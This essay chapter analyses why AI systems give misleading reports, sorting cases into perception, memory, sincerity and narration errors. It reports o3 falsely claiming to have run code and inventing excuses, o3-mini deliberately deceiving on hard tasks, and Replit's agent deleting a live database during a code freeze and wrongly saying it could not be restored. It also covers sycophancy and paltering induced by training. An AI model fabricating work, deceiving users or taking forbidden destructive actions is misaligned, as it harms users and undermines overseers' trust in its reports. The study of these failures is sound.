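OpenAI gave Transluce, the research organisation behind Zhang's study of coding sessions, early access to a reasoning model called o3. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), Transluce reported that o3 often claimed to have done things it could not have done. It repeatedly claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 gave one that it claimed to have generated and checked with a Python program. The number was not prime. When the user challenged the answer, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. In other conversations, it claimed to have done the work on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

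The meaning of these statements is clear, so we can go straight to asking what the model believed. Three explanations are worth considering, and Transluce raised the second and third.

| Explanation | What it could explain | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 was lying | The first claim and the later excuses | Asked neutrally, o3 says it cannot run code, and it stops claiming to when an unchecked answer is acceptable |
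| Training rewarded invention | The first claim and the later excuses | A copy of the model from before reinforcement learning makes such claims less often |
| o3 had lost its earlier reasoning | Only the later excuses | The excuses disappear when the model gets its earlier reasoning back |

The third explanation is that o3 no longer had its reasoning when the user asked how it had found the number. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before each reply, but the software removed it before the next turn. The model could therefore see the number and its own claim to have used Python, but not the reasoning that led to either. This can't account for the first claim, because the reasoning was still in the context window when o3 made that claim. The input at that point also contained no result from any program.

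Transluce suggested two ways training might have rewarded fabrication. A grader that checks only the final answer encourages guessing, as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined do. Pretending to run a program may also help a model reach the right answer on some tasks, and the habit could then carry over to conversations where it misleads people. OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. The reasoning models were trained differently and also lost their reasoning between turns, and either difference could explain the higher rate.

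The best evidence for lying comes from a related model, o3-mini. Halstead and Westover gave it tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out an algorithm exactly as written and giving the result. They point out that when a model without written reasoning falsely claims success, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception. They could read o3-mini's reasoning, and they report that it frequently revealed intentional deception on certain difficult requests. They think this behaviour might be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before answering, but they also suggest other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them.

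The first two explanations are compatible. Training may explain how o3 acquired the habit, while the charge of lying concerns what the model believed when it made the claim. Under the definitions used here, a false claim is a sincerity error if the model believes otherwise, even if training rewarded the claim.

The first claim is probably a sincerity error. The input plainly contained no program or result, and a closely related model apparently knew when it was making such things up. The later excuses are at least partly memory errors, like those of an agent whose test log has dropped out of the context window. But o3 could have replied that it no longer knew how it had found the number, so, as with the guessed birthdays, the confidence of the answer may be a sincerity error even if the content is a failure of recall. o3 may also have been indifferent to whether it had run anything, which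 none of the four headings covers.

The case for the first verdict, insincerity, would fail if o3 consistently answered yes to a neutral question, "Can you run code in this conversation?", because it would then have had a false belief about its tools. Testing the third explanation requires putting the discarded reasoning back, which only OpenAI could have done. Outsiders can't run either test now on the version that Transluce used.

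### Gemini and the folder that may not have existed

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost his files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025. Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to another one. The agent ran a command to create the new folder one level up, behaved as though the command had worked, and started moving files. Afterwards it could not find them.

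According to Gupta, the new folder never existed, so Windows treated its name as a file name. Each file the agent moved replaced the previous one until only one was left.

The overwriting theory has less support than its repetition suggests, because the accounts that repeat it amount to one source. A copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage quotes Gupta's warning that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and had written the analysis with the help of AI. The incident database lists the explanation as an allegation. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells the sequence of commands and notes that Gupta's post is no longer online.

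Several people in the discussion disputed the theory. One pointed out that if it were right, there should have been a file with the folder's name on the desktop, but the output showed none. Another said that Windows gives an error message instead of moving several files to a folder that doesn't exist. A third said that Windows creates the folder. Running the same command in the same way on the same version of Windows would settle that disagreement in a few minutes. How the command is run matters because Windows normally prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file but, according to one commenter, doesn't when the command comes from a batch file.

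The agent's statements still need sorting, and the verdict depends on what the model received after it tried to create the folder:

- If the software passed back an error and the model took it for success, the model made a perception error.
- If the software passed back nothing, or cut off the error, the information never reached the input. The model then made an unjustified assumption, which none of the four headings fits well.
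- If the model read the result correctly but misremembered how Windows moves files, it made a memory error.

A log of what appeared on Gupta's screen can't fully settle this, because the model may have received different input. One commenter had seen some coding tools that didn't tell the model when a terminal command had failed, and others that shortened the output until it was useless. The agent also said that it could see only the files inside its project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside it, so the agent might have had no way to check even if it had suspected a problem.

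The agent was probably sincere. It looked for the folder, as it would if it believed the folder existed, and it reported the loss in harsh terms. "My review of the commands confirms my gross incompetence", it wrote, adding that the first command had "likely failed silently". If the command did fail silently, the agent had no error message to misread.

That confession is weak evidence of the cause. The word "likely" shows that the agent was inferring the cause from the conversation, and an investigator could make the same inference by reading it. The remorse is weak evidence too. Another user in the discussion quotes Gemini apologising for a series of ordinary coding mistakes with "I am beyond embarrassed" and "I am truly sorry". A model that writes this way about routine bugs will also do so about a disaster, whatever caused it.

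The evidence supports at most an honest mistake. The agent misjudged the result of a command, which could be a perception error, but a missing result would explain it about equally well. The raw tool result, including the exit code (a number that a program returns to signal success or failure), would show which explanation is right.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

A few days before Gupta lost his files, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr's first-hand account, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and after eleven warnings in capital letters.

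The four headings apply to what the agent said or left out, not to the deletion, which was an action. The agent's statements need separate treatment.

| Statement or omission | Relevant evidence | Likely heading |
|---|---|---|
| The database could not be restored | It could, but the agent had no access to the documentation on restoring it | Memory |
| The agent allegedly concealed the deletion | It admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked | Sincerity or narration, with no test to separate them |
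| It had "panicked instead of thinking" | Only the agent's own answer to a question about its motives | None can be assigned |

The first statement did the most damage, because it nearly stopped Lemkin from trying to recover the data. The agent said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit had no rollback function. Replit did have one, and Lemkin used it successfully. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described the function as returning an app to an earlier checkpoint and reversing "any database changes" made since.

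SaaStr accuses the agent of deception and fabrication, but also mentions that the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, which is a different explanation. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

There is more evidence for ignorance than for lying. Without the documentation in its input, the agent had to rely on what its weights contained about a particular company's product, and models are often wrong about such details. The agent also had little apparent reason to lie, since an agent that wanted to play down its mistake would have told Lemkin that he could reverse it.

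The model may still have had an incentive to say that recovery was impossible. Lemkin was already angry when he asked about it, and training may have taught the model that upset users respond well to a complete admission of guilt. Saying that nothing could be restored made the admission more complete. An investigator could test this by asking the same agent what a rollback restores, once in a calm conversation and once after an accusation. If the agent described the function correctly only in the calm conversation, the verdict would change to a sincerity error. If it was wrong in both but right when given the quick-start page, the memory verdict would hold.

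An earlier part of the conversation could also change the classification. If the agent had used a rollback on day three and that exchange was still in the context window on day nine, the input contained the information the agent needed. The error would then be one of perception, or of sincerity if the agent had read the exchange correctly.

The evidence that the agent concealed the deletion is weaker than the headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the question that produced the confession: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its offences. Its answer shows it could identify the deletion, so if its earlier reports omitted it, ignorance is an unlikely reason. Determining whether an incentive explains the omission would require the incentive test, and the published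 exchanges don't include one.

The question was also very leading, which casts little doubt on the deletion, since the data was missing, but much more on the agent's account of its motives, which followed further questions from Lemkin. When asked to score the catastrophe, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100. As Shkolnikov's secret-number game showed, a model's account of an earlier choice may not exist until someone asks for it. People often say they "panicked" to excuse a mistake, and a model trained on human writing could say the same even if no particular state caused the deletion.

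Replit's response is consistent with a memory error. Within days, it announced that the agent would have mandatory access to the internal documentation, which is the right remedy for an agent that doesn't know what the product can do. SaaStr says the agent would now "presumably" describe the options accurately. Even if the false denials stopped completely, that would not prove the diagnosis, because Replit made other changes at the same time, including one-click restoration.

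### Claude Code's missing reasoning

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic published a post-mortem that traced the complaints to several changes in its own software. One of these changes is the clearest memory failure of the four cases, because the evidence comes from the software's history and not from what Claude said about itself.

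Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to process all of it again at every turn. If a user returns after more than an hour, the copy is no longer available and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that someone resuming a conversation of 900,000 tokens could use up a significant part of their allowance with a single message (InfoQ, 2026). To reduce this processing, Anthropic began on 26 March to remove Claude's older written reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

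The removal was supposed to happen once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. According to InfoQ, Claude kept working but with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic describes the behaviour as "forgetful and repetitive", and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Suppose a user asked Claude on 5 April why it had chosen a database, and Claude gave a reason that contradicted its reasoning from an hour earlier. If the bug had removed that reasoning from the input, Claude made a memory error. Rereading the input or knowing more about databases would not have helped. Anthropic had to repair the software that managed the context window.

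An investigator can also rule the bug out in some cases, because it affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 only between 26 March and 10 April, and only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A similar mistake on 12 April, or in a session without a break, must have had another cause. If the saved input still contained the reasoning, the mistake would instead be a perception error.

Users could not have worked this out from the symptoms, because Anthropic had made other changes that affected different models at different times. From 16 to 20 April, for example, an instruction to write less, combined with other changes to the prompt, reduced code quality, including in Opus 4.7. Together, the problems looked like what Anthropic calls "broad, inconsistent degradation". Sorting the complaints by how they sounded would have grouped failures with quite different causes.

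The case also bears on o3, which lost its reasoning between turns by design. Anthropic describes forgetfulness and repetition in Claude Code during those two weeks, but no invented laptops or copying slips like o3's. This gives some reason to think that lost reasoning alone did not cause o3's excuses, and that something else contributed, such as training that rewarded a confident answer. The evidence is weak, because the models differ and a summary of complaints may leave out rarer behaviour.

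### Would two people sort these cases alike?

Hacker News commenters who read the same Gemini transcript disagreed about what counts as lying, as well as about Windows. One argued that a language model cannot lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive, and preferred to call all such outputs hallucinations or mistakes. Another was willing to call a false statement a lie if it advances an objective. These two would sort many sincerity errors differently even if they agreed on every fact. The working definitions of belief and incentive avoid this argument, since both refer to how the model answers under different conditions. But two people may still reach different verdicts when nobody has tested the model under those conditions.

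Developers' headings also differ in whether they imply a cause. The heading "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol implies one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the heading "Misrepresenting tool results", which doesn't imply a cause, and puts that section among its case studies, outside the part on sabotage and deception.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which shows how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance:

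κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, sorts the failures of groups of models working together into 14 types. Its human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, the best-known figure for agent failures and an encouraging one. A language model used as an annotator reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

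Agreement would probably be lower with the four-way scheme. The annotators compared their labels over several rounds and revised the definitions as they went, so the 0.88 measures agreement among people who had learned to apply their scheme together. A newcomer with only the written definitions would probably do worse. Their labels also mostly describe events visible in the transcript, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, while a label like "sincerity error" describes why something happened.

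Questions about causes seem harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, tested whether automated methods could find the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which the decisive mistake occurred. The best results matched the human labels 53.5 per cent of the time for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step. Newer models would probably do better, and these figures don't measure how often people agree with each other. But they suggest that finding the statement to classify is a substantial task. Two investigators who choose different statements from the Replit conversation may correctly put the failure under different headings.

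Even one person can be inconsistent, as Kwon was when he labelled the same business emails twice.

Nobody seems to have measured how well raters agree on the four headings themselves. Anyone who does should report more than a single kappa, which can hide a boundary that raters can't apply. In the following invented example, two raters each sort the same 100 misleading reports. The rows show the first rater's verdicts and the columns show the second's.

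| | Perception | Memory | Sincerity | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 22 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory | 2 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Sincerity | 0 | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| Narration | 1 | 1 | 2 | 21 |

The raters agreed on 68 of the 100 reports. Each rater used each of the four headings 25 times, so chance agreement is 25 per cent and kappa is 0.43/0.75, or 0.57, which many researchers would call moderate. But both raters chose either memory or sincerity for 45 of the reports, and they agreed on only 25 of those. Kappa for that group is 0.11, so the raters were barely better than chance at telling a lie from a failure of recall. Merging the two headings would raise kappa for the whole set to 0.81.

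The real cases suggest the same weakness. Perception and memory errors can be hard to tell apart when records are missing, as with Gemini, but a saved copy of the input would normally settle the question. Two people with Anthropic's dates and a copy of the session should classify the Claude Code failure the same way. Telling sincerity errors from narration errors was difficult only for Replit's alleged concealment, though the problem would come up more often in a sample of routine work reports.

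The hardest distinction to draw in these cases is between a sincerity error and a mistaken belief, usually one that comes from faulty recall. Whether o3 lied about its laptop and whether Replit's agent knew about the rollback both depend on this distinction. A transcript alone is rarely enough to make it, because a model that has forgotten can write the same sentence as one that is lying. An investigator needs to ask neutral questions and change the incentive, using the same version of the model with the same instructions and tools. The version of o3 involved was never public, and Replit began changing its agent within days of the incident, which made the conversation harder to repeat.

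## Failures that fit none of the four, or more than one

Several failures in the earlier sections fit none of the four headings. One coding agent read a plugin's test result correctly but expected too much from it. Gemini's agent may have assumed a command had worked because it received no result. o3's claims to have run code may not have depended on whether it had run any.

A fifth category is worth adding only if it leads an investigator to a different test or repair. By that standard, reasoning errors deserve their own category. Indifference to truth can be covered by widening the definition of sincerity errors. False material from other people belongs outside the list because the model did not cause it. A deeper objection is that a model has no beliefs and so has nothing to be sincere about.

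### Reasoning errors

The four dangers fit a witness whose job is to report what happened. A bystander describes a car and a red light, and the jury works out who was to blame. Bystanders also infer some things, such as that a driver was drunk. Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows such an opinion if it rests on what the witness perceived and needs no specialised knowledge.

Under Rule 702, experts draw the inferences that need specialised knowledge. The rule requires enough facts or data, reliable principles and methods, and a reliable application of them to the case. An expert can have the right facts and a sound method and still apply it badly. The hearsay dangers do not include this fault, and Roth's "analytical error" groups it with misperception.

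The gap matters more for language models because people often use them as experts. *MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) counted reasoning separately from perception and knowledge. It tested 18 models on 1,212 questions about figures from architecture and civil engineering papers. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52 per cent right, while a panel of architects and engineers got 95 per cent. The researchers read every wrong answer and put it in one of five categories. The table's last column, which is not from the paper, gives the nearest heading in the four-way scheme.

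| Category | Share of failures | Example | Nearest heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 20.3% | Follows the most prominent of four overlapping curves instead of the right one | Perception |
| Grounding | 14.5% | Finds the right force on a diagram but reads −142 kN as +138 kN | Perception |
| Principle | 21.7% | Reads the graph correctly but interprets it by intuition instead of the engineering definition | Memory, or none |
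| Composition | 35.8% | Has every quantity right but leaves one out of the sum, and gets 60 mm instead of 80 mm | None |
| Consistency | 7.7% | Identifies the signs of one kind of structural failure, then names another | Narration |

About 35 per cent of these failures were misreadings, and at least 36 per cent were faulty reasoning. The "principle" errors could be errors of memory or of reasoning. If the model states the engineering definition correctly when someone asks for it without the graph, it had the principle in memory and failed to apply it.

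Other studies give very different proportions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests basic tasks, about 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Du and colleagues kept only questions whose difficulty came from reasoning rather than illegible figures, so their sample would naturally contain more reasoning errors. The proportions also depend on how errors are defined. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 per cent of 8,573 failures on visual tasks to perception and only 5 per cent to reasoning. But another 41 per cent fall under "latent inference", which covers mistakes about things the picture does not show, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. Those are also inferences, so the share of reasoning errors is either 5 or 46 per cent, depending on whether they are counted.

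The usual test for a memory error, supplying the missing fact, does not distinguish it well from a reasoning error. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language questions, gave two models the knowledge they needed for 702 questions. One model, K-EXAONE, corrected 91.0 per cent of its recall errors, but also 75.9 per cent of the errors in which it had stated a rule correctly and misjudged when it applied. The other, Solar Open, corrected 84.7 and 78.9 per cent respectively. If the two causes are assumed to be equally likely at the start, a successful correction raises the probability of a recall error from 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent for K-EXAONE and 52 per cent for Solar Open.

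A better test is to ask the model for each premise separately. In the example from Du and colleagues, the model left a base thermal resistance out of its calculation. An investigator could ask it for each quantity, including that resistance, and then for the final answer. If the model gets every quantity right each time and still answers 60 mm, it has made a reasoning error. The model may also get the premises right only when asked for them one at a time, as Li and colleagues found with agents that could read facts but not combine them. That is also a reasoning failure, which breaking the task into steps might fix but a sharper image or a search engine would not.

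Classifying an answer as a reasoning failure also requires correct reasoning. In one example from *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory software, a man called Marek gives a carved coin only to people who have been his friends for at least seven years. A user who has known Marek for eight years asks whether he will give them the coin, and the model replies that he probably will but that it isn't guaranteed. *MemFail* counts this as a reasoning failure. But the model's answer looks better than that diagnosis, because seven years of friendship is required for the coin but doesn't guarantee it, and one of the notes the model had retrieved described Marek as "usually" ready to give the coin after seven years.

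Answers that contradict the model's own working fit the existing categories. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 132 failures involved simple text procedures, and in 42 of them the model derived the correct result but then gave a different final answer. Such a failure is a narration error if the model gives the derived result whenever it is asked again and no incentive explains the slip.

### Two errors in one report

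Suppose a test log shows three failures. An agent misreads it as showing two, then reports that everything passed because only a clean run counts as finished. When asked neutrally how many tests failed, it says two. The agent has made both a perception error and a sincerity error, so a form that allows only one label would leave one of them unrecorded. The two errors need separate fixes, because an agent that reads the log correctly may still conceal the failures.

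Forcing a single label can also distort the totals. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied twelve models solving mathematics problems in eleven languages. He set out to measure a failure he calls "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. A second category, "Reasoning Drift", covered solutions that began well and went wrong at a later step. An inspecting model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each category separately, and a program then assigned the first label that matched.

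Half the failures (775 of 1,546) had evidence for more than one category. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was tested first, but Drift was the most common in eleven of them when tested first instead. Across the six possible testing orders, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 per cent.

Nearly all the overlap was between Collapse and Drift, both kinds of reasoning error, so the 50 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often perception, memory, sincerity and narration errors coincide. The lesson about order still applies, because investigators can count overlaps later only if they record every heading the evidence supports instead of stopping at the first match.

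Beesetty also had native speakers judge 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the inspecting model about which answers were right (a kappa of 0.93), but hardly at all about which were cases of Collapse (0.09). The category was usable, since agreement between two people working independently was 0.66 where both gave a definite verdict. The inspecting model had used a broader definition than the people had. When Beesetty gave it the same instructions, its agreement with the second group of people rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Anyone who tests the four headings on several raters should therefore give them all identical definitions and examples before concluding that the headings are the problem.

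### Indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to deny it, from speakers who want to produce an effect on the listener and do not care whether their words are true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measurement. They estimate a model's belief in a statement, p, from the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question. They also record whether the model claims in its answer that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The Bullshit Index is

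BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation r is near 1 when the claims match the beliefs and near −1 when they contradict them. In an invented example, a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

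| Claims about the four statements | r | Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 | Systematic lying |
| True, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 | Mostly indifferent |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 | Indifferent |

The index is undefined for a model that claims every statement is true, because the formula needs the model to call some statements true and others false. Such a model may still be as indifferent to the truth as any other.

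The main experiment simulated an online shop. A user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant's private information about the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or did not mention it. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

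| Information given to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. The models' multiple-choice answers suggested that the training had left their beliefs largely intact but weakened the connection between those beliefs and their claims. Some connection remained, since the trained model still made the claim 30 points less often when the product lacked the feature than when it had it. A wholly indifferent assistant would make the claim equally often in every row.

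These models are old and small, and their training rewarded satisfaction more crudely than a commercial developer probably would. The result is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction this way can produce indifference, but weak evidence of how common indifference is in models from late 2026.

The bottom row is a sincerity error. The model had information that the product lacked the feature but claimed the opposite, and training had given it an incentive to do so. The middle row is harder to classify because the model had no information to contradict. The working definition of a sincerity error, stating what the model did not believe, can cover this case if "did not believe" includes having no belief either way. When neutral answers disagree with one another, the model may be guessing, so the investigator also needs to check whether it admits ignorance as soon as a wrong answer is penalized.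 If it does, its earlier confidence was insincere.

The definition of a sincerity error also has to cover true statements. Liang and colleagues measured paltering, which means misleading someone with facts that are literally true, as when an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. Training made paltering more common and more harmful. Its estimated effect on the quality of users' decisions went from −0.49 to −0.89, making it more harmful than unverified claims. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive without saying anything false. A detector that looks for falsehood is poorly suited to such cases. A sincerity error is therefore better defined as a case where an incentive explains why the model conveyed something it did not believe, whether its words were false, unfounded or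 selectively true.

Making "bullshit" a separate heading has two drawbacks. People do not recognise it consistently. When Liang and colleagues asked human raters to label its forms, agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The term can also cover too much. Hicks and colleagues call any statement made without concern for truth "soft bullshit", even if the speaker has no hidden aim. Anyone who thinks language models are never concerned with truth would have to put every output under this heading, which would then no longer help to find the cause of a failure.

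### Flattery

A user asks a model to assess a business plan, and the model replies that the plan is excellent. Liang and colleagues count flattery, or sycophancy, as a form of bullshit. Shi and colleagues treat it as a boundary case, because a habit left by training and a deliberate bid for good ratings would produce the same words. They think most current flattery is probably a habit.

Both are sincerity errors under the four-way scheme if an incentive explains the gap, as in their supplement example. The model's belief here is a judgement rather than a fact, but an investigator can still look for a stable judgement. Suppose the model gives the plan six out of ten when it doesn't know the author, and nine when the user claims to have written it. Who wrote the plan doesn't affect its quality, so the extra three points are flattery.

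Agreement about facts is harder to interpret, because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. A model that changes its answer after a pharmacist objects may be behaving sensibly. One check is to attribute the same opinion to an absent colleague with the same qualifications. If the model changes its answer only when the opinion is the user's, the change is probably sycophantic. If it changes its answer equally often in both cases, it may have changed its belief. Giving the opinion too much weight would then be a reasoning error.

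### False material from others

A model that reads a forged invoice, like the one described earlier, can report a false total without making any error itself. Evidence law has a rule for statements that pass through several people. A nurse might write in a hospital record that a patient's son said his mother had fallen downstairs. Both the note and the son's remark are hearsay, so under Rule 805 a court can admit the whole only if a hearsay exception covers each part. Checking each part separately also works for a chain of models, because every link can fail in its own way.

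In an invented example, a supplier's price list misprints the price of a pump as £90 instead of £900.

| Link | What it passes on | Error at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | £90 | A misprint by the supplier |
| Model that extracts prices | "£90, looks low, unconfirmed" | None |
| Model that summarises the extract | "The pump costs £90" | Narration, if no incentive explains the missing warning |
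| Model that writes the budget | "Ten pumps will cost £900" | None |

An investigator who questioned only the last model would find that it had read its input and multiplied correctly. The investigator has to trace the claim back to the last link where it was right, but here it was wrong at every link. The most useful fix is to the summary, which dropped a warning that would have led someone to check.

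If each of four links in a chain preserves a claim 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the claim survives the whole chain about 81 per cent of the time. Repetition can hide this loss, because three models that all give £90 look like three sources even when they share one. Keeping the original document attached to the claim lets a reader see that they share a source.

In Beesetty's study, translation errors looked like mistakes by the models. The Bengali and Chinese translations of certain problems lacked a crucial clause, so the question no longer matched the official answer. The models solved the problems as translated, but the inspecting model marked many of their solutions as Compositional Collapse. It found Collapse 4.18 times as often as the native speakers did on these problems, compared with 1.17 times as often on the others.

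A model can still be at fault when its source is wrong. If an invoice gives two different totals and the model reports one without comment, it may have overlooked the other. If a user asks for the amount owed and the model answers "£4,000" when its only evidence is the invoice, the user can't tell from the answer where the figure came from. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a category called "premise hijacking", in which a model accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it. This category describes the result but not the cause, which depends on whether the assumption came from the user, a misread document or the model's own faulty recall.

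### Does a model believe anything?

All these classifications rely on a working definition of belief. A critic may object that a language model predicts words and believes nothing. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) discusses two well-known versions of this view. Emily Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that joins bits of language without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan compares it to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge although nobody would say it literally knows anything.

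Tribe answered a similar objection in footnote 9 of his article, about the "uncompromising behaviorist" described earlier. He replied that a speaker's eyesight and honesty matter even without talk of belief, and that jurors will probably reason about the speaker's state of mind even if doing so is a mistake. Readers of a chatbot's answers also reason about its state of mind. When Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", it encouraged Lemkin to imagine a state of mind, whether or not it had one.

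Levinstein and Herrmann argue that keeping track of the truth might help a system predict text, so whether a particular model has beliefs is largely a matter for experiment. But they doubt that researchers know how to measure a model's beliefs.

Researchers trained probes on true and false sentences, using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. On negated versions of such sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Adding negated sentences from another subject to the training data raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in simple sentences but was not truth. A different kind of probe, which needs no labels and looks for pairs of statements that cannot both be true, mostly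 learned to detect the word "not".

Even an accurate probe might not reveal a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite, as you can tell from the shares he buys. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann say a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can be wrong. Most lie detectors establish only that the pattern carries the information.

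Hollinsworth and colleagues' results show that probes have improved since 2023, and *Did you lie?* found that detectors of instructed lies work better on more capable models. The condition about use still applies.

Levinstein and Herrmann raise another difficulty for neutral questions. Anything in a prompt, or missing from it, can influence the answer, so no question is free of context. A neutral question therefore shows what the model answers in one more context, which the investigator chose because it doesn't obviously reward a falsehood. That is enough for the working definition, but it means that "belief" refers to a pattern of answers rather than to whatever produces them.

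### A rule about sincerity

When people assert something, they normally present themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore showed this with sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. A model that used assertion as people do should treat such sentences as odd for the same reason.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 statements in this form. The models generally accepted them less often than coherent statements and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with written reasoning, and by 40 without, when a fictional speaker called Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it. This is the right reaction, because reading a statement aloud doesn't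 commit the reader to it.

The researchers then checked whether the models were reasoning about Robin. They described twelve situations and asked how likely she was to say the odd sentence in each. Separately, they gave the sentence and asked how likely each situation was. A consistent judge would accept only situations in which Robin might say the sentence. With written reasoning, the models accepted 27 to 58 per cent of the situations their own earlier answers had ruled out, depending on the model family. In their reasoning, the models often cited the paradox instead, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of cases.

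Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. This gives the critic some support, because a model can describe the rule of sincerity without applying it to a speaker. But the experiments concern Robin's sentences rather than the models' own, so they don't show whether a model's assertions follow its consistent answers. The incentive test measures this directly.

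### When a model reports on itself

Neutral questions and confessions both rely on a model's statements, sometimes about itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) proposes two conditions for treating such a statement as evidence of the state it describes. The statement must be about the system that produces it (the reference condition), and the state must help cause the statement (the causation condition). An old recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the causation condition because today's weather did not influence it.

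Šekrst applied these conditions to what small open models say about consciousness. The finished version of OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies when asked directly. It claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked for a one-word answer, with wording that favoured neither side, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times.

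The denials came from the example conversations used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant, where the phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens. The phrase never appears in the 383 billion tokens of text used to train Pythia, an older model. People chose the example conversations without access to the model's internal states, so the denials are no better as evidence than the claims. The largest model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading models.

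The causation condition is easier to satisfy for the reports that matter most in this scheme. An investigator can give an agent the same instructions with two different test logs, one clean and one with three failures. If the agent's answers to a neutral question change with the log, the log helped produce them. An investigator can't run this experiment on an agent's claim that it panicked, because there is no independent way to switch the panic on and off.

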